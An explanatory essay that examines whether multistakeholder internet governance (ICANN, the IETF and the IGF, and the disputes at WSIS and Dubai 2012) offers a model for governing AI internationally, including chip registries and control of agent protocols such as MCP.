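# Multistakeholder internet governance (ICANN, IETF, IGF) as a model for global AI governance

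## How the internet is governed, and why governments disagree about it

The internet is a collection of separately owned networks that exchange data under common rules. There are more than 70,000 of them, according to *What Is Internet Governance?*, an explainer from the Internet Society, a non-profit that campaigns for an open internet. No single government or company runs the whole internet. Private, voluntary and UN bodies manage the few things the networks must share, and people who want AI governed across borders have proposed each of the main bodies as a model.

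Names on the internet have to be unique. The domain name system (DNS) turns names such as example.org into the numerical addresses computers use, and it depends on the root zone, a single master list of top-level domains (.com, .org, .ke). Addresses have to be unique for the same reason telephone numbers do. Computers exchanging data must also follow the same protocols, the technical rules for packaging and delivering data, or they cannot read each other's traffic. A network that used its own names, addresses or protocols would mostly cut itself off from the rest of the internet, so operators have a reason to conform even where no law requires it.

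Nearly everything else can differ from country to country. A state can decide what speech is illegal, who pays tax on an online sale or what a firm may do with personal data, and its networks will still connect to the rest of the internet.

Three bodies matter most, and they hold different kinds of power. ICANN, a California non-profit, has coordinated domain names since 1998, along with the central records of root zone entries, address blocks and protocol numbers (the IANA functions). Its power comes from contracts, because a company that wants to run a domain such as .shop must accept ICANN's terms to have it added to the root zone. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open body of individuals, writes the internet's main technical standards. Adopting them is voluntary, and they spread because people want their equipment to work with everyone else's. The Internet Governance Forum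 (IGF) is a yearly UN meeting on internet policy, open to all groups. It doesn't negotiate agreements, so any influence it has comes from what participants do afterwards.

This arrangement is usually called multistakeholder governance. Companies, engineers, civil society and governments all take part, and governments do not have the sole say. The rival model is multilateral governance, in which states make the rules through treaties or intergovernmental bodies.

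### The summit and the division of roles

Treaties between states had governed the international post and telephone networks for more than a century, but the internet grew up outside them. ICANN kept the central records under a contract with the US Department of Commerce, which also authorised changes to the root zone. Huston (2025) recalls in *Internet Governance* that other nations saw an internet essentially under a single sovereign state, whether the US role was called control or safeguarding.

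They took the complaint to the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), which the UN held in Geneva in December 2003 and in Tunis in November 2005. In Geneva, governments agreed that authority over internet-related public policy is "the sovereign right of States" (reprinted by the publisher Tudor Rose). They could not agree on which institutions should exercise it, and asked the UN Secretary-General to convene a group to prepare for the Tunis meeting.

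The Working Group on Internet Governance (2005) had 40 members from governments, companies and civil society, who sat as individuals and on an equal footing. They defined internet governance as the development and application by all three groups, "in their respective roles", of the shared principles, norms, rules, decision-making procedures and programmes that shape how the internet evolves and is used. The quoted phrase was the most politically important part of the definition, because it included all three groups without promising them an equal say. The members then assigned lawmaking, treaty-making and oversight to governments. They gave companies roles including self-regulation and innovation, and civil society tasks such as raising awareness and mobilising citizens.

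The group was blunter about the American role. Its list of priority problems opened with "unilateral control by the United States Government" of the root zone, and the members agreed that no single government should have a pre-eminent position. They disagreed about the remedy and sent the summit four models. One would have added no new overseer, but perhaps given governments a stronger voice inside ICANN. The other three would have created some kind of intergovernmental council. The most far-reaching would have transferred the Commerce Department's functions to a Global Internet Council anchored in the UN. ICANN would have been accountable to that council, and companies and civil society would have been limited to giving advice.

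Governments had not divided neatly into two groups. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency, published comments on the working group's process in which the European Union said it wanted both to build on the existing "bottom-up public-private partnership" and to have a platform where all governments could discuss policy.

None of the councils was created. Huston writes that the United States apparently refused to consider any change to its position, and the summit postponed the question. The World Summit on the Information Society's *Tunis Agenda for the Information Society* (2005) sets out what governments did agree on. They adopted the working group's definition almost word for word and then assigned roles. States kept policy authority as a sovereign right. The private sector was to have an important role "in the technical and economic fields",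 and civil society was to have one "especially at community level". Intergovernmental organisations would facilitate coordination, and international organisations would help develop technical standards and related policies.

Each camp could cite parts of the resulting text in its favour. The signatories recognised that existing arrangements, with the private sector leading day-to-day operations, had "worked effectively". They also declared that all governments should have an equal role and responsibility, and called for "enhanced cooperation" to let governments exercise that role, except in technical and operational matters that did not affect public policy. They agreed that countries should not be involved in decisions about another country's domain, such as .ke for Kenya. They also asked for the creation of the IGF, without an oversight function or binding powers.

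### Where the word came from

The founders of these institutions did not see themselves as building a multistakeholder model, according to a keynote speech by internet governance scholar Milton Mueller (Internet Governance Project, 2024). During the founding of ICANN, people often said "privatization", but nobody said "multistakeholder". The IETF did not use the word either, and its participants represented only themselves, which is close to the opposite of representing a stakeholder group. As far as Mueller can tell, the term came from UN summits of the 1990s, which were starting to admit civil society. The internet community adopted it between 2002 and 2005, during and because of WSIS, when it needed language that governments and NGOs around the UN would accept.

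Mueller thinks those who welcomed the working group's definition gave something up, because they accepted on paper that public policy belonged to states. In practice, private bodies went on making policy for names and addresses, and governments sat as advisers to a corporation. He also objects that the word "multistakeholder" does not specify who decides. Any organisation can invite many people to a meeting and call the process multistakeholder. Mueller is a partisan here, since he wants people to defend self-governance by non-state actors openly under that name, but the objection holds regardless of his politics. It applies with some force to AI proposals that promise to include everyone but do not specify how decisions get made.

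### The case for states and the case against them

The argument for multilateral governance starts from governments' mandate. A government can claim to speak for a population, and its citizens can remove it, at least in a democracy, whereas nobody elected the people who take part in ICANN. Companies owe their first duty to shareholders, and Huston adds that when that duty and the public interest diverge, "corporate self-interest necessarily wins".

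The second claim is that intergovernmental bodies treat nations equally, since a small poor state has the same vote as a large rich one. In an open meeting, influence goes to whoever can afford to keep attending, and the working group found that the frequency and location of global meetings kept away people from more remote places. It also found high costs and limited access at some intergovernmental organisations.

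Defenders of the multistakeholder model first point to the expertise it draws on. The Internet Society's *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) describes a system where each group contributes what it knows and anyone can read, implement and build on the protocols without paying a membership fee. At the ITU's governing conference, by contrast, engineers and companies attend as observers without a vote.

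Speed is another argument for private governance over governance by states, but it is weaker than it looks because private institutions can be slow too. The telecommunications treaty that states rewrote in 2012 dated from 1988, before most people had heard of the internet. But by Mueller's account, ICANN went through 13 years of internal turmoil before it found stability.

The third answer is protection from censorship. Mueller argues that states are among the most prominent censors, and asks why China, Saudi Arabia, Russia and other countries "manifestly hostile to the open Internet" should help manage its critical resources. A government with authority over the master list would have power over everything reached through it. This is a serious worry, and it weakens the argument from mandate, since some of the governments pressing that argument hardest do not face free elections. It weakens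 the argument from equality less. A democratic government in Africa or Latin America had no more say over the root zone than an autocratic one, and supporters of the multistakeholder model could hardly defend Washington's privilege on their own principles. Even Mueller calls it a "massive deviation" from the model. The United States gave up its oversight of the root zone in 2016.

### Dubai, 2012

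The dispute came to a vote at the World Conference on International Telecommunications (WCIT-12), which the ITU held in Dubai from 3 to 14 December 2012. The conference met to revise the International Telecommunication Regulations, the treaty on how networks connect across borders and settle their accounts. Almost 1,600 delegates from 151 states considered 1,275 proposals, according to the ITU's *Conference concludes in Dubai* (2012).

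Several of those proposals could have affected the internet. Delegates argued over whether the treaty should cover only "recognized operating agencies" or all "operating agencies", a wider class that might include internet companies as well as telephone carriers. Draft articles addressed network security and spam. Other proposals would have added detailed terms for exchanging and terminating traffic, which one country said could distort the market. Some states wanted the preamble to recognise that states have a right of access to international telecommunication services. Opponents replied that human rights belong to individuals and that a telecommunications conference was not the place to create new ones.

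Most of this was diluted in the final text. The traffic provisions went into a separate resolution, which mainly invites states to collaborate and refers the subject for study. The first article of the ITU's *Final Acts of the World Conference on International Telecommunications* (2012) excludes "the content-related aspects of telecommunications" and covers only companies that a state has authorised or recognised to provide international services to the public. Article 5A requires states to "individually and collectively endeavour to ensure the security and robustness" of networks. Article 5B says they "should endeavour" to prevent unsolicited bulk electronic communications, and no longer uses the word "spam". The right of access for states stayed in after a vote. None of the articles mentions the internet, but a non-binding resolution attached to the treaty does, and it repeats the line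 from Tunis about an equal role for all governments.

The United States refused to sign, as did the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. eWeek's *WCIT Treaty Talks End in Dubai With Walkout of U.S., Allies* reported that they objected to late wording that would extend the treaty to the internet. They feared how the treaty might later be used, though the text alone makes their objection look like an overreaction. A state cannot block bulk messages without some way to identify them, and it can justify a great deal in the name of "security". Fierce Wireless' *Fear and loathing at the WCIT* (2012) noted that some critics, including the American ambassador Terry Kramer, admitted a fairly big gap between what the treaty made possible and what was likely to happen.

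Eighty-nine states signed the treaty on the last day. The conference chairman said 55 did not (Khalil, 2012, *89 nations sign controversial UN telecom treaty*), while eWeek counted the United States and 55 others. The signatories on the ITU's list include China, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Iran, but also Brazil, Argentina, Indonesia and South Korea, so the split was not simply between autocracies and democracies. Both sides could claim victory. The ITU's Secretary-General, Hamadoun Touré, said the signatories represented most of the world's people and the great majority of those still offline. A commentary on CircleID (2012), a news site for the internet industry, pointed out that the states that stayed out still dominated internet traffic.

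The new rules were to apply from 1 January 2015, but only among states that accepted them. The rest stayed under the 1988 text, which left the world with two telecommunications regimes. The United States had opposed state control of the internet in Dubai while holding a form of it at home, and six months later Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance made that position much harder to maintain. According to Mueller, the two episodes together pushed the Commerce Department to announce in early 2014 that it would end its oversight of ICANN.

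Governments still disagree about the treaty. When ITU members met in Doha in November 2026, some wanted to reopen negotiations on it and others wanted to end the review. The Internet Society opposed a new conference because it feared repeating the 2012 split. The meeting closed on 27 November with 158 states signing its Final Acts, but CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* found nothing in the closing announcement about how delegates had settled the dispute.

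### Why the split matters for AI

The same meeting made international AI standards one of the ITU's priorities, so some of the argument over AI will take place there too. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes American internet policy as market-driven, European policy as rights-driven and Chinese policy as state-driven. It finds similar divisions in domestic AI rules and predicts that they will spread to global efforts. Any proposal to put AI under a UN agency, or under a body in which companies sit beside governments, will therefore go to states that have been arguing over that choice for the internet since 2003.

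The 89 states that signed the treaty in Dubai could not bind the countries that carried most of the traffic, and an AI treaty would have the same weakness without the states where the leading developers work. A majority would probably have even less power over AI. In 2012 much of the relevant capacity was in the states that refused to sign. The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, were on opposite sides in Dubai, so neither camp could now build a working regime and wait for the other to join.

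The coalition behind the multistakeholder model has also loosened. Huston writes that the United States has largely stopped working to hold it together, and Mueller points to American and European regulators who now claim authority over routing or root servers in the name of security.

Mueller's main doubt about applying the model to AI is that AI lacks the shared dependency that held the internet's institutions together. Those institutions survived these disputes because everyone, whatever their politics, needed the same list of names. He calls that a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no party gains by changing course alone. AI has "no centralized root zone", he says, and a country that trains models under its own rules doesn't lose its connection to anyone. He finds it laughable to think that all the interests in AI would agree on a common institutional home. That may be too sweeping,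 since some parts of AI, such as the formats software agents use to exchange messages, benefit from compatibility. For the rest, states would need another reason to stay in a shared institution.

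## ICANN: a private corporation in charge of a single list

In the early 1990s, a few computer scientists ran the domain name system. Jon Postel, at the University of Southern California, kept the records of who operated each top-level domain, and a company called Network Solutions registered names in .com under an agreement with the US government. In *What the History of Internet Governance Tells Us About the Future*, Mueller told Hendrix (2025) that names became valuable once the internet opened to the public, and the engineers found themselves making policy on markets and trademark conflicts. The immediate dispute was over whether to add new top-level domains and who would profit from them.

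The Clinton administration did not want a national regulator or the ITU to settle such questions. Its Framework for Global Electronic Commerce (1997) called for a global space governed by contract, and the Commerce Department left the internet community to form a non-profit corporation that everyone could accept. Postel gathered a board, somewhat secretly by Mueller's account, and ICANN began work in late 1998.

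The department planned to give up its contract with ICANN and its say over root zone changes within about two years, but it kept both for eighteen, largely because few people trusted ICANN. The department had approved the corporation on the understanding that members would help elect the board, but ICANN delayed the elections and reduced the number of elected seats. In 2000 internet users elected some directors, including critics such as Karl Auerbach and Andy Müller-Maguhn, a member of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association. Mueller, who had argued for elections, says the rest of the board isolated them. ICANN then abolished the elections and instead offered working groups, comment periods and review committees, which let outsiders take part in almost all of its work without the power to remove anyone.

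### Where ICANN's power comes from

A change to the root zone starts with a request to ICANN, whose staff check it. Verisign, which bought Network Solutions, then edits the master file and distributes it to the root servers, which direct computers to each top-level domain. Anyone can copy this file and add entries, but hardly anyone else would see them because network operators around the world rely on the same root servers.

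ICANN can also reassign an entry. In August 2001 it transferred Australia's domain, .au, from Robert Elz to a newly formed Australian body over Elz's objection (*ICANN as Regulator*).

A registry, the company that operates a generic domain such as .com or .shop, must have a contract with ICANN for the domain to be in the root zone. Registries sell names through retailers called registrars, which ICANN accredits and requires to pass certain terms on to their customers. Someone who buys a name in Lagos therefore accepts rules made by a Californian corporation, usually without having heard of it.

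Trademark disputes show how far ICANN's contractual power reaches. Postel's guidelines had given registries no role in these disputes beyond supplying contact details. ICANN's accreditation policy of March 1999, which *ICANN and Antitrust* quotes, committed registrars to follow any dispute procedure ICANN might later establish. ICANN adopted one the same year, and a trademark owner can now win the transfer of a domain name through private arbitration rather than in court. ICANN has much less control over country domains such as .ke, since many of their operators have no comparable contract.

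The contracts also fund ICANN. In CircleID's *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?* (2026), Charles Mok, a Stanford researcher who serves on ICANN's nominating committee, links this income to the uniqueness of names. Each name must lead to one place, so registries and registrars can charge for it, and ICANN collects part of the money. Registrars pay ICANN roughly 20 US cents per name per year and registries pay separately, for a total of about $150 million a year. When ICANN invited applications for new top-level domains in 2012, it received 1,930 at $185,000 each. ICANN depends financially on the companies it regulates rather than on governments.

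Policy for generic domains starts in a council where registries, registrars, business users and non-commercial users have seats. If a large enough majority of the council backs a recommendation, the board must adopt it unless more than two-thirds of the directors vote against it. The policy then binds registries and registrars under their existing contracts.

Governments sit on a separate Governmental Advisory Committee. They cannot make policy, but when they agree on advice without a formal objection, the board needs the votes of 60% of its directors to reject it and must then look for a solution that both sides can accept.

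*From Firms to Computation* (2025) presents ICANN as a successful case of polycentric governance, the political economist Elinor Ostrom's term for a system with several decision-making centres at different levels. It praises, among other features, the community's power to remove the board. The community lacked that power for ICANN's first 18 years and gained it only because the US government was giving up its oversight of ICANN.

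### The end of American oversight

After the Dubai conference and the Snowden disclosures, US control of the root zone was hard to defend. American surveillance did not use the root zone, but Mueller thinks linking the two politically was not entirely unfair, since both raised the question of whether the United States could be a neutral steward.

In March 2014 the Commerce Department announced that it would hand over its role and asked ICANN to organise a plan. The plan had to have broad community support and keep the domain name system secure and the internet open. The department also ruled out any replacement led by governments or an intergovernmental body, which excluded the councils that states had discussed before the Tunis summit. Accountability reform became a further condition.

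Under the contract, the department could threaten to award the IANA functions to someone else if ICANN misbehaved. Negotiators had to replace that threat. Their working group first proposed making the community ICANN's sole legal member, a status with extensive rights under Californian law. ICANN's board objected, and the two sides settled on making the community a "designator", a weaker status that carries an enforceable right to appoint and remove directors.

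Five groups exercise these rights together as the Empowered Community. They represent generic domains, country domains, the regional address registries, ordinary users and governments. The groups can remove a single director or recall the whole board. They can reject a budget, a strategic plan or an ordinary change to the bylaws, and they must approve any change to the most important bylaws. Rejecting a budget or recalling the board takes the support of four of the five groups. Governments have no vote when the other groups challenge a board decision that followed the governments' advice. ICANN also moved the IANA functions into a subsidiary so that the community could eventually transfer them to another operator.

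These are real powers, and few international organisations give people outside government anything similar. But they are hard to use, and the people who can use them are not representative of internet users. Mueller concedes that participation takes time and money that mostly specialists and businesses with a commercial interest can spare.

Opponents in Washington nearly stopped the handover. Congress barred the Commerce Department from spending money on it, which helped delay it by a year. Senator Ted Cruz argued that President Obama was giving the internet to Russia and China and that censorship would follow. Four state attorneys general sued in Texas, but on 30 September 2016 a judge refused to intervene, and the contract expired that night.

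Cruz's prediction has not held up. In 2022 the pressure to cut people off came instead from Ukraine, which asked ICANN to revoke Russia's domains after the invasion. The Tony Blair Institute's *Revitalising Global Internet Governance* (2022) estimated that this would have blocked around 5 million sites. ICANN refused, and Georgia Tech's *How a Decades-Old Tech Battle Remains as Relevant Today as Ever* reports that Mueller counts the refusal as evidence of neutrality. The decision would have been much harder to present as neutral if the US Commerce Department had still been authorising changes to the root zone, because the US government was then imposing sanctions on Russia.

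### Two tests: .africa and .org

DotConnectAfrica, founded by Sophia Bekele, and a South African registry backed by the African Union both applied to run .africa in 2012. The Governmental Advisory Committee objected to Bekele's application, and ICANN's board stopped it. She challenged the decision through the Independent Review Process, in which outside arbitrators decide whether ICANN has broken its own rules. In July 2015 they found that it had, partly because the board had accepted the governments' objection without adequate inquiry.

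ICANN resumed its evaluation, decided that Bekele lacked the required support from African governments, and gave .africa to her rival in 2017. She sued in California and lost, because her company had told the arbitrators that it had no right to go to court.

Bekele was a party to the case, and her account in CircleID's *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory* (2026) is an advocate's. She alleges staff misconduct and says ICANN advised the African Union to join the governments' committee and oppose her there. No court tried those allegations. She also argues more generally that winning a review changes little, and cites another case in which a company won its review and $235,000 in fees but never got the domains it had applied for. This is not unusual in itself, since courts that review government agencies often send decisions back to them too, but an applicant who distrusts ICANN has no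 other supplier to go to.

It is harder to say who captured whom. ICANN's rules required government support for a name like .africa, and the African Union had a better claim to speak for Africans than either applicant. Bekele calls the outcome "sovereignty subcontracted", meaning that governments got their way through a private body. A supporter of multilateral governance might reply that governments should have made the decision themselves, and openly.

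The .org dispute involved industry more directly. In November 2019 the Internet Society, which owned the .org registry, agreed to sell it to Ethos Capital, a private equity firm, for $1.135 billion. A few months earlier, ICANN had removed the cap on .org prices despite thousands of mostly hostile public comments. A former ICANN chief executive was also advising the buyer. Charities and other non-profits feared higher prices and weaker protection from censorship. The registry's contract required ICANN's consent to the change of control, and in April 2020 the board refused it, citing the deal's $360 million of debt among its reasons.

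Most commenters got the result they wanted, but the new accountability powers had little to do with it. The community had no vote on the sale, and recalling the board would have been an extreme response. Two weeks before the decision, California's attorney general, who supervises the state's non-profits, had urged ICANN to reject the deal. Four years after the US government gave up its oversight of ICANN, the attorney general was still one of the few people outside the organization whom its board had to take seriously. Mueller lists the episode among ICANN's continuing problems because it exposed both weak accountability and the influence of American jurisdiction.

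### Where Maas and his co-authors place ICANN

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, has done much of the work of sorting proposals for international AI institutions. Maas and José Jaime Villalobos (2023), in the Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions*, divide them into seven models:

| Model | Example |
|---|---|
| Scientific consensus-building | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change |
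| Political consensus-building and norm-setting | OECD, G7, G20 |
| Coordination of policy and regulation | World Trade Organization |
| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | International Atomic Energy Agency |
| Stabilisation and emergency response | Financial Stability Board |
| International joint research | CERN |
| Distribution of benefits and access | Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance |

Maas and Villalobos list ICANN under norm-setting. They cite Gutierrez and others, who reviewed cases of soft law (rules without legal force) and counted ICANN among the more successful ones. They also cite Turner, who recommends ICANN as a model for AI because it produces useful internet policy.

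The norm-setting label fits ICANN badly. Maas and Villalobos describe norm-setting bodies as places where states move towards agreement and set informal standards, but ICANN's members are mostly not states, and a registry that ignores its policies can lose its contract. ICANN also doesn't meet the review's definition of an institution, which covers only intergovernmental bodies and arrangements. The review seems to include ICANN because other people had cited it. Maas (2024) left it out when he listed examples of the same model in *Crafting International Institutions for Advanced AI*.

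A closer parallel to ICANN is a policy coordination proposal by Trager and others for an organisation that would certify whether countries meet international AI standards. Members would restrict trade with countries that fail. Like ICANN, the organisation would make access to something valuable conditional on following rules. But ICANN inherited a list everyone already used, whereas governments would have to create the trade barriers and maintain them at some cost to themselves.

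ICANN's power comes mostly from its control of the root zone, which an AI forum would not have. Misclassifying ICANN as a body that works through norms makes its model look easier to copy, because it suggests that an inclusive AI forum could achieve something similar by holding similar meetings.

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) asks whether AI should have one central body or many. A central body can have more political weight, and it saves poorer states and civil society groups the expense of following many forums, but it is slow to build. In trade, 19 countries needed eight months to agree on a tariff cut in 1947, while the round that began in 1986 took 125 parties 91 months. A central body also gives lobbyists a single target, although a scattered system favours powerful actors who can send people to every meeting. The paper concludes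 that much depends on design, and that locking in a bad central institution could be worse than fragmentation.

They describe internet governance as diffuse, with separate venues for technical standards, cybercrime, human rights and warfare. Within that system, ICANN is highly centralised but has only one narrow job. Its history supports their warning about lock-in, because the accountability problem of 1998 had no serious remedy until 2016, when the United States had something to trade for one.

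Maas's book *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025) favors governance by many institutions. *A Review of Matthijs M. Maas' Book, Architectures of Global AI Governance* (Rayón-Viña, 2026) reports that Maas expects AI governance to grow among existing regimes, including those for telecommunications and cybersecurity, and thinks a polycentric system can adapt faster and is harder to capture. Such a system could include a body like ICANN as one component with a limited task. Rayón-Viña criticizes Maas for saying less about why actors who benefit from opacity or speed would accept restraints. ICANN never had to solve that problem, because companies needed its list.

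### AI without a root zone

Mok bases his case against copying ICANN on this difference. He writes that people once wanted "one world, one Internet", but nobody sane wants one world with one AI. Users want a choice of systems, and most governments see AI sovereignty as a way to protect their autonomy, languages and culture, whereas people associate internet sovereignty with shutdowns. When Bekele's response treated him as a supporter of the ICANN model, he replied that ICANN cannot be a model for AI, and that its useful lesson is to give people outside government and big companies a share of the decisions. She then pointed out that he had called ICANN a "potential model" in 2024.

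Alejandro Pisanty, a former ICANN director, answered Mok's article in a mailing-list thread opened by Crépin-Leblond (2026). He wrote that AI has no central point of control or coordination, "not yet at least", which agrees with Mueller's remark about the missing root zone. Pisanty still thinks multistakeholder governance could help with some AI problems, provided people define them narrowly first. He expects powerful companies to deny a problem, then accept the weakest regulation available and try to capture the regulator. He also asks who would pay. ICANN collects fees through its list, but an AI body without such a list would need money from governments or from the companies it oversees.

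*Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) adds that ICANN deals with an "exceptionally narrow and easily defined category of disputes". This narrowness may be the more serious obstacle. ICANN could refuse Ukraine's request because its job was to keep the list accurate, whatever people did with the names on it. Many proposals for AI would instead have an institution use its control over a shared resource to prevent dangerous behaviour. Even if AI had a root zone, using it that way would give up the restraint that made ICANN tolerable to rival governments.

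Advanced chips are the best candidate for an AI counterpart to ICANN's list. Training and running the most capable models takes large numbers of them, and very few companies can make them. Cihon and colleagues noted in 2020 that the supply of computing power was highly concentrated and that regulating it would affect almost every use of AI. Maas and Villalobos mention Balwit's proposal for a registry of advanced chips, possibly run by an international agency. Such a registry would be much like the IANA functions.

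But denying a country advanced chips gives it a reason to make its own, because a second supply, though enormously expensive to build, would be useful to its owner even if nobody else bought from it. A country excluded from the root zone would gain little from running a rival one, because a copy is free to make but useless unless others adopt it. Control over chips also weakens after the sale, since a chip keeps working without its maker's permission unless someone has built in a way to stop it. And models can be used without the chips that trained them. Mueller gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese model that anyone can copy.

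The politics differ as well. In 1998 the United States was willing to give the root zone to a private body because it expected an open internet to serve its interests. It now uses export controls on chips to hold back a rival, and a neutral corporation would not help it do that. A chip registry could still help governments verify an agreement on AI, but they would have to reach the agreement first and punish those who stayed off the list.

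## The IETF: technical standards that nobody is obliged to adopt

Unlike ICANN, the IETF has no root zone to control and no contracts to enforce, and a company can ignore its standards without breaking any rule. Yet almost everything online depends on those standards, which include TCP and IP for moving data between networks and HTTP for carrying web pages. If AI has no equivalent of the root zone, voluntary standards look like the easiest part of internet governance to copy.

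The IETF began in January 1986 among researchers who had worked with ARPANET, the US Defense Department's experimental network. Governments have no delegations or reserved seats in it. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) compares it with the bodies that now control AI agent protocols, the shared formats that AI agents use to connect to tools, users or each other.

### From draft to standard

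The IETF has no members, and anyone can write a proposal and post it as an Internet-Draft, which expires after six months unless its authors update it. If enough people are interested in a problem, they ask for a session to test whether it deserves a working group. The Internet Engineering Steering Group, a committee of senior engineers, decides whether to create the group and approves a charter that limits its work.

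The working group then argues over the text, mostly on a public mailing list, and takes no votes. At a 1992 meeting, the computer scientist David Clark said that the IETF rejected "kings, presidents and voting" and believed in "rough consensus and running code". Voting would make little sense because the IETF has no members, so nobody could say who was entitled to vote, and a company could win by sending more employees.

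In a meeting, the chair may ask people who favour a proposal to hum, then those who oppose it. The volume gives a rough idea of opinion in the room, but the chair still has to find out what the objections are and whether the group has dealt with them. A few engineers who have found a serious flaw can hold up a proposal that almost everyone else likes, while a larger number who simply prefer something else may not be able to. Many participants never travel to meetings, so the chair confirms the result on the mailing list.

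"Running code" means that participants expect to see working software, preferably from more than one team, because two teams that build from the same specification soon discover where it is ambiguous.

When the group finishes its draft, the steering group invites comments from the whole IETF and decides whether to approve it. The approved text is published as a Request for Comments (RFC), though not every RFC is a standard. ARPANET's researchers chose the name to signal that nothing in the series was official.

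Someone who thinks a chair misjudged the consensus can complain to the chair, then to the steering group member responsible for that area, then to the full steering group. The final appeal normally goes to the Internet Architecture Board, which oversees long-term technical direction.

The IETF draws ten volunteers at random to serve for a year and appoint the members of these boards. Attending three of the last five meetings is one way to qualify for the draw. Twenty eligible participants can also petition for a recall committee, again drawn at random, which can remove a leader by a three-quarters majority.

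A lottery is hard to rig, but it can only pick from people who take part, and many take part because an employer pays. Bucknall and colleagues note that companies employ engineers to work on standards full time and that a handful of firms supply the contributors behind many key protocols. They cite an analysis in which the most influential 10% of contributors wrote between 32% and 42% of RFC drafts from 2010 to 2019. This isn't as bad as it sounds, since a small core does much of the work in most volunteer projects, and authorship doesn't show whether people wrote in their employers' interest. But the figure leaves out anyone who gave up before writing a draft, and critics describe a confrontational culture that shuts out non-profits.

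### How TCP/IP beat the official standards

Each new user of a protocol makes it more valuable to the next. Economists call this a network effect, and it explains how a standard can spread without anyone enforcing it. TCP/IP did have some enforcement at the start, when ARPANET permanently disabled its old protocol on 1 January 1983 and left TCP/IP as the only option on that network.

The main rival to the internet's protocols in the 1980s was Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a set of standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the body that later became the ITU's standards arm. The European Community, national telephone administrations and manufacturers such as IBM backed it. National delegations tried to agree on complete specifications before anyone had built working versions. Their compromises made the specifications so complex that manufacturers struggled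 to produce equipment that worked together.

Universities, meanwhile, were already using TCP/IP. By the early 1990s many of the ISO committees working on OSI were coordinating by email sent over TCP/IP, which OSI was meant to replace. The web's rapid growth after 1993 established TCP/IP as the standard, and American and European requirements to use OSI faded.

TCP/IP prevailed more because engineers had tested it in use before OSI was ready than because volunteers had defeated governments. The US Defense Department had paid for much of the internet's early development, and OSI had large companies behind it.

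### Who controls the agent protocols

AI agents need shared formats for much the same reason that networks did. Without them, a developer has to build a separate connection for each tool an agent uses, such as a calendar or a database. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to provide a single format, and OpenAI, a competitor, adopted it four months later. By February 2026 there were more than 70,000 potential MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents. The internet took about two decades to reach a similar number of connected computers.

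In December 2025 Anthropic donated MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. Lawfare reported that the companies involved had committed to "community-driven innovation". Eight of them, the most the charter allows, hold top-tier membership: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each appoints one person to the governing board and one to the technical committee. Members in the next tier share one board seat, and the rest have none.

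Control of MCP itself is even more concentrated. Two lead maintainers hold "ultimate authority over MCP's direction and governance" for life, and only they can propose changes to that governance. Contributors have no procedure for removing them. For the foundation's first three years, Anthropic, Block and OpenAI can each veto changes to its charter.

Bucknall and colleagues worry, without accusing anyone of abuse, that maintainers could use these powers to favour their employers' products or to refuse a feature, perhaps a security feature, that their employers dislike. The obvious defence is that a fast-growing project needs a few people to keep the design coherent. Bucknall and colleagues accept that those people might also push through a security fix that an open committee would debate for years.

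Still, other Linux Foundation projects give contributors more control than MCP does. Contributors to Kubernetes, which manages software across large groups of servers, elect its steering committee. At PyTorch, a toolkit for building AI models, the core maintainers can remove their leader. Unhappy MCP developers could copy the code and start a rival project, but many of the companies that might support one already back MCP.

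### The IETF's own work on AI

The IETF started with AI crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for AI companies. In January 2025 it created a working group on how publishers can express preferences to them (*Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers*, by the group's chairs, Nottingham and Krishnan, 2025). It moved more slowly on agents. A year later Cullen Jennings, writing on the IETF blog, was still working out which parts of agent communication needed standards. A session in March 2026, listed in the Internet Society's *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (catalist)*, aimed only to coordinate existing efforts.

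The attempt to form a working group on agents took place in Vienna on 23 July 2026. Engineers from Nokia, China Mobile, Huawei, Cisco and Alibaba wanted a protocol that would let agents keep track of a shared task as it passed between companies and devices. According to the IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026), participants in a non-binding show of hands favoured forming the group by 154 to 51 but rejected its proposed scope by 124 to 38. Although 137 people offered to write or review drafts, only 42 said they would implement the protocols, which is a poor sign in an organisation that values running code.

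None of those five companies has one of the Agentic AI Foundation's eight top seats, all held by American firms. At the IETF, an engineer from Huawei can take part on the same terms as one from Google.

But the IETF can't make MCP's developers follow its work. The organisers in Vienna acknowledged in their slides that the group could coordinate with outside protocols but not direct them. One participant asked why MCP's developers would rebuild it on an IETF layer for managing sessions, the continuing exchanges between agents. Five days later, MCP's new specification dropped the handshake that opened a session. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* presents this as part of a break with earlier versions. A supporter of the IETF proposal had argued that MCP's trouble with sessions proved the need for a separate layer. The chairs took the disagreement over scope back to the mailing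 list.

Other organisations are writing AI standards too. *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) found less direct duplication than one might expect between the IETF and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards. It also lists ISO, the ITU and several industry groups. A UN advisory body has proposed an exchange to bring such efforts together.

### Whether compatibility makes anyone safer

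In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) of RAND, an American research organisation, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption products and genetic engineering. He asks whether each posed safety risks, had both military and civilian uses, was hard for newcomers to develop, and involved physical assets that someone could control. The internet had both kinds of use and controllable physical assets, and its barriers to entry fell over time. In his assessment, it is the only one of the four that did not pose security or safety risks.

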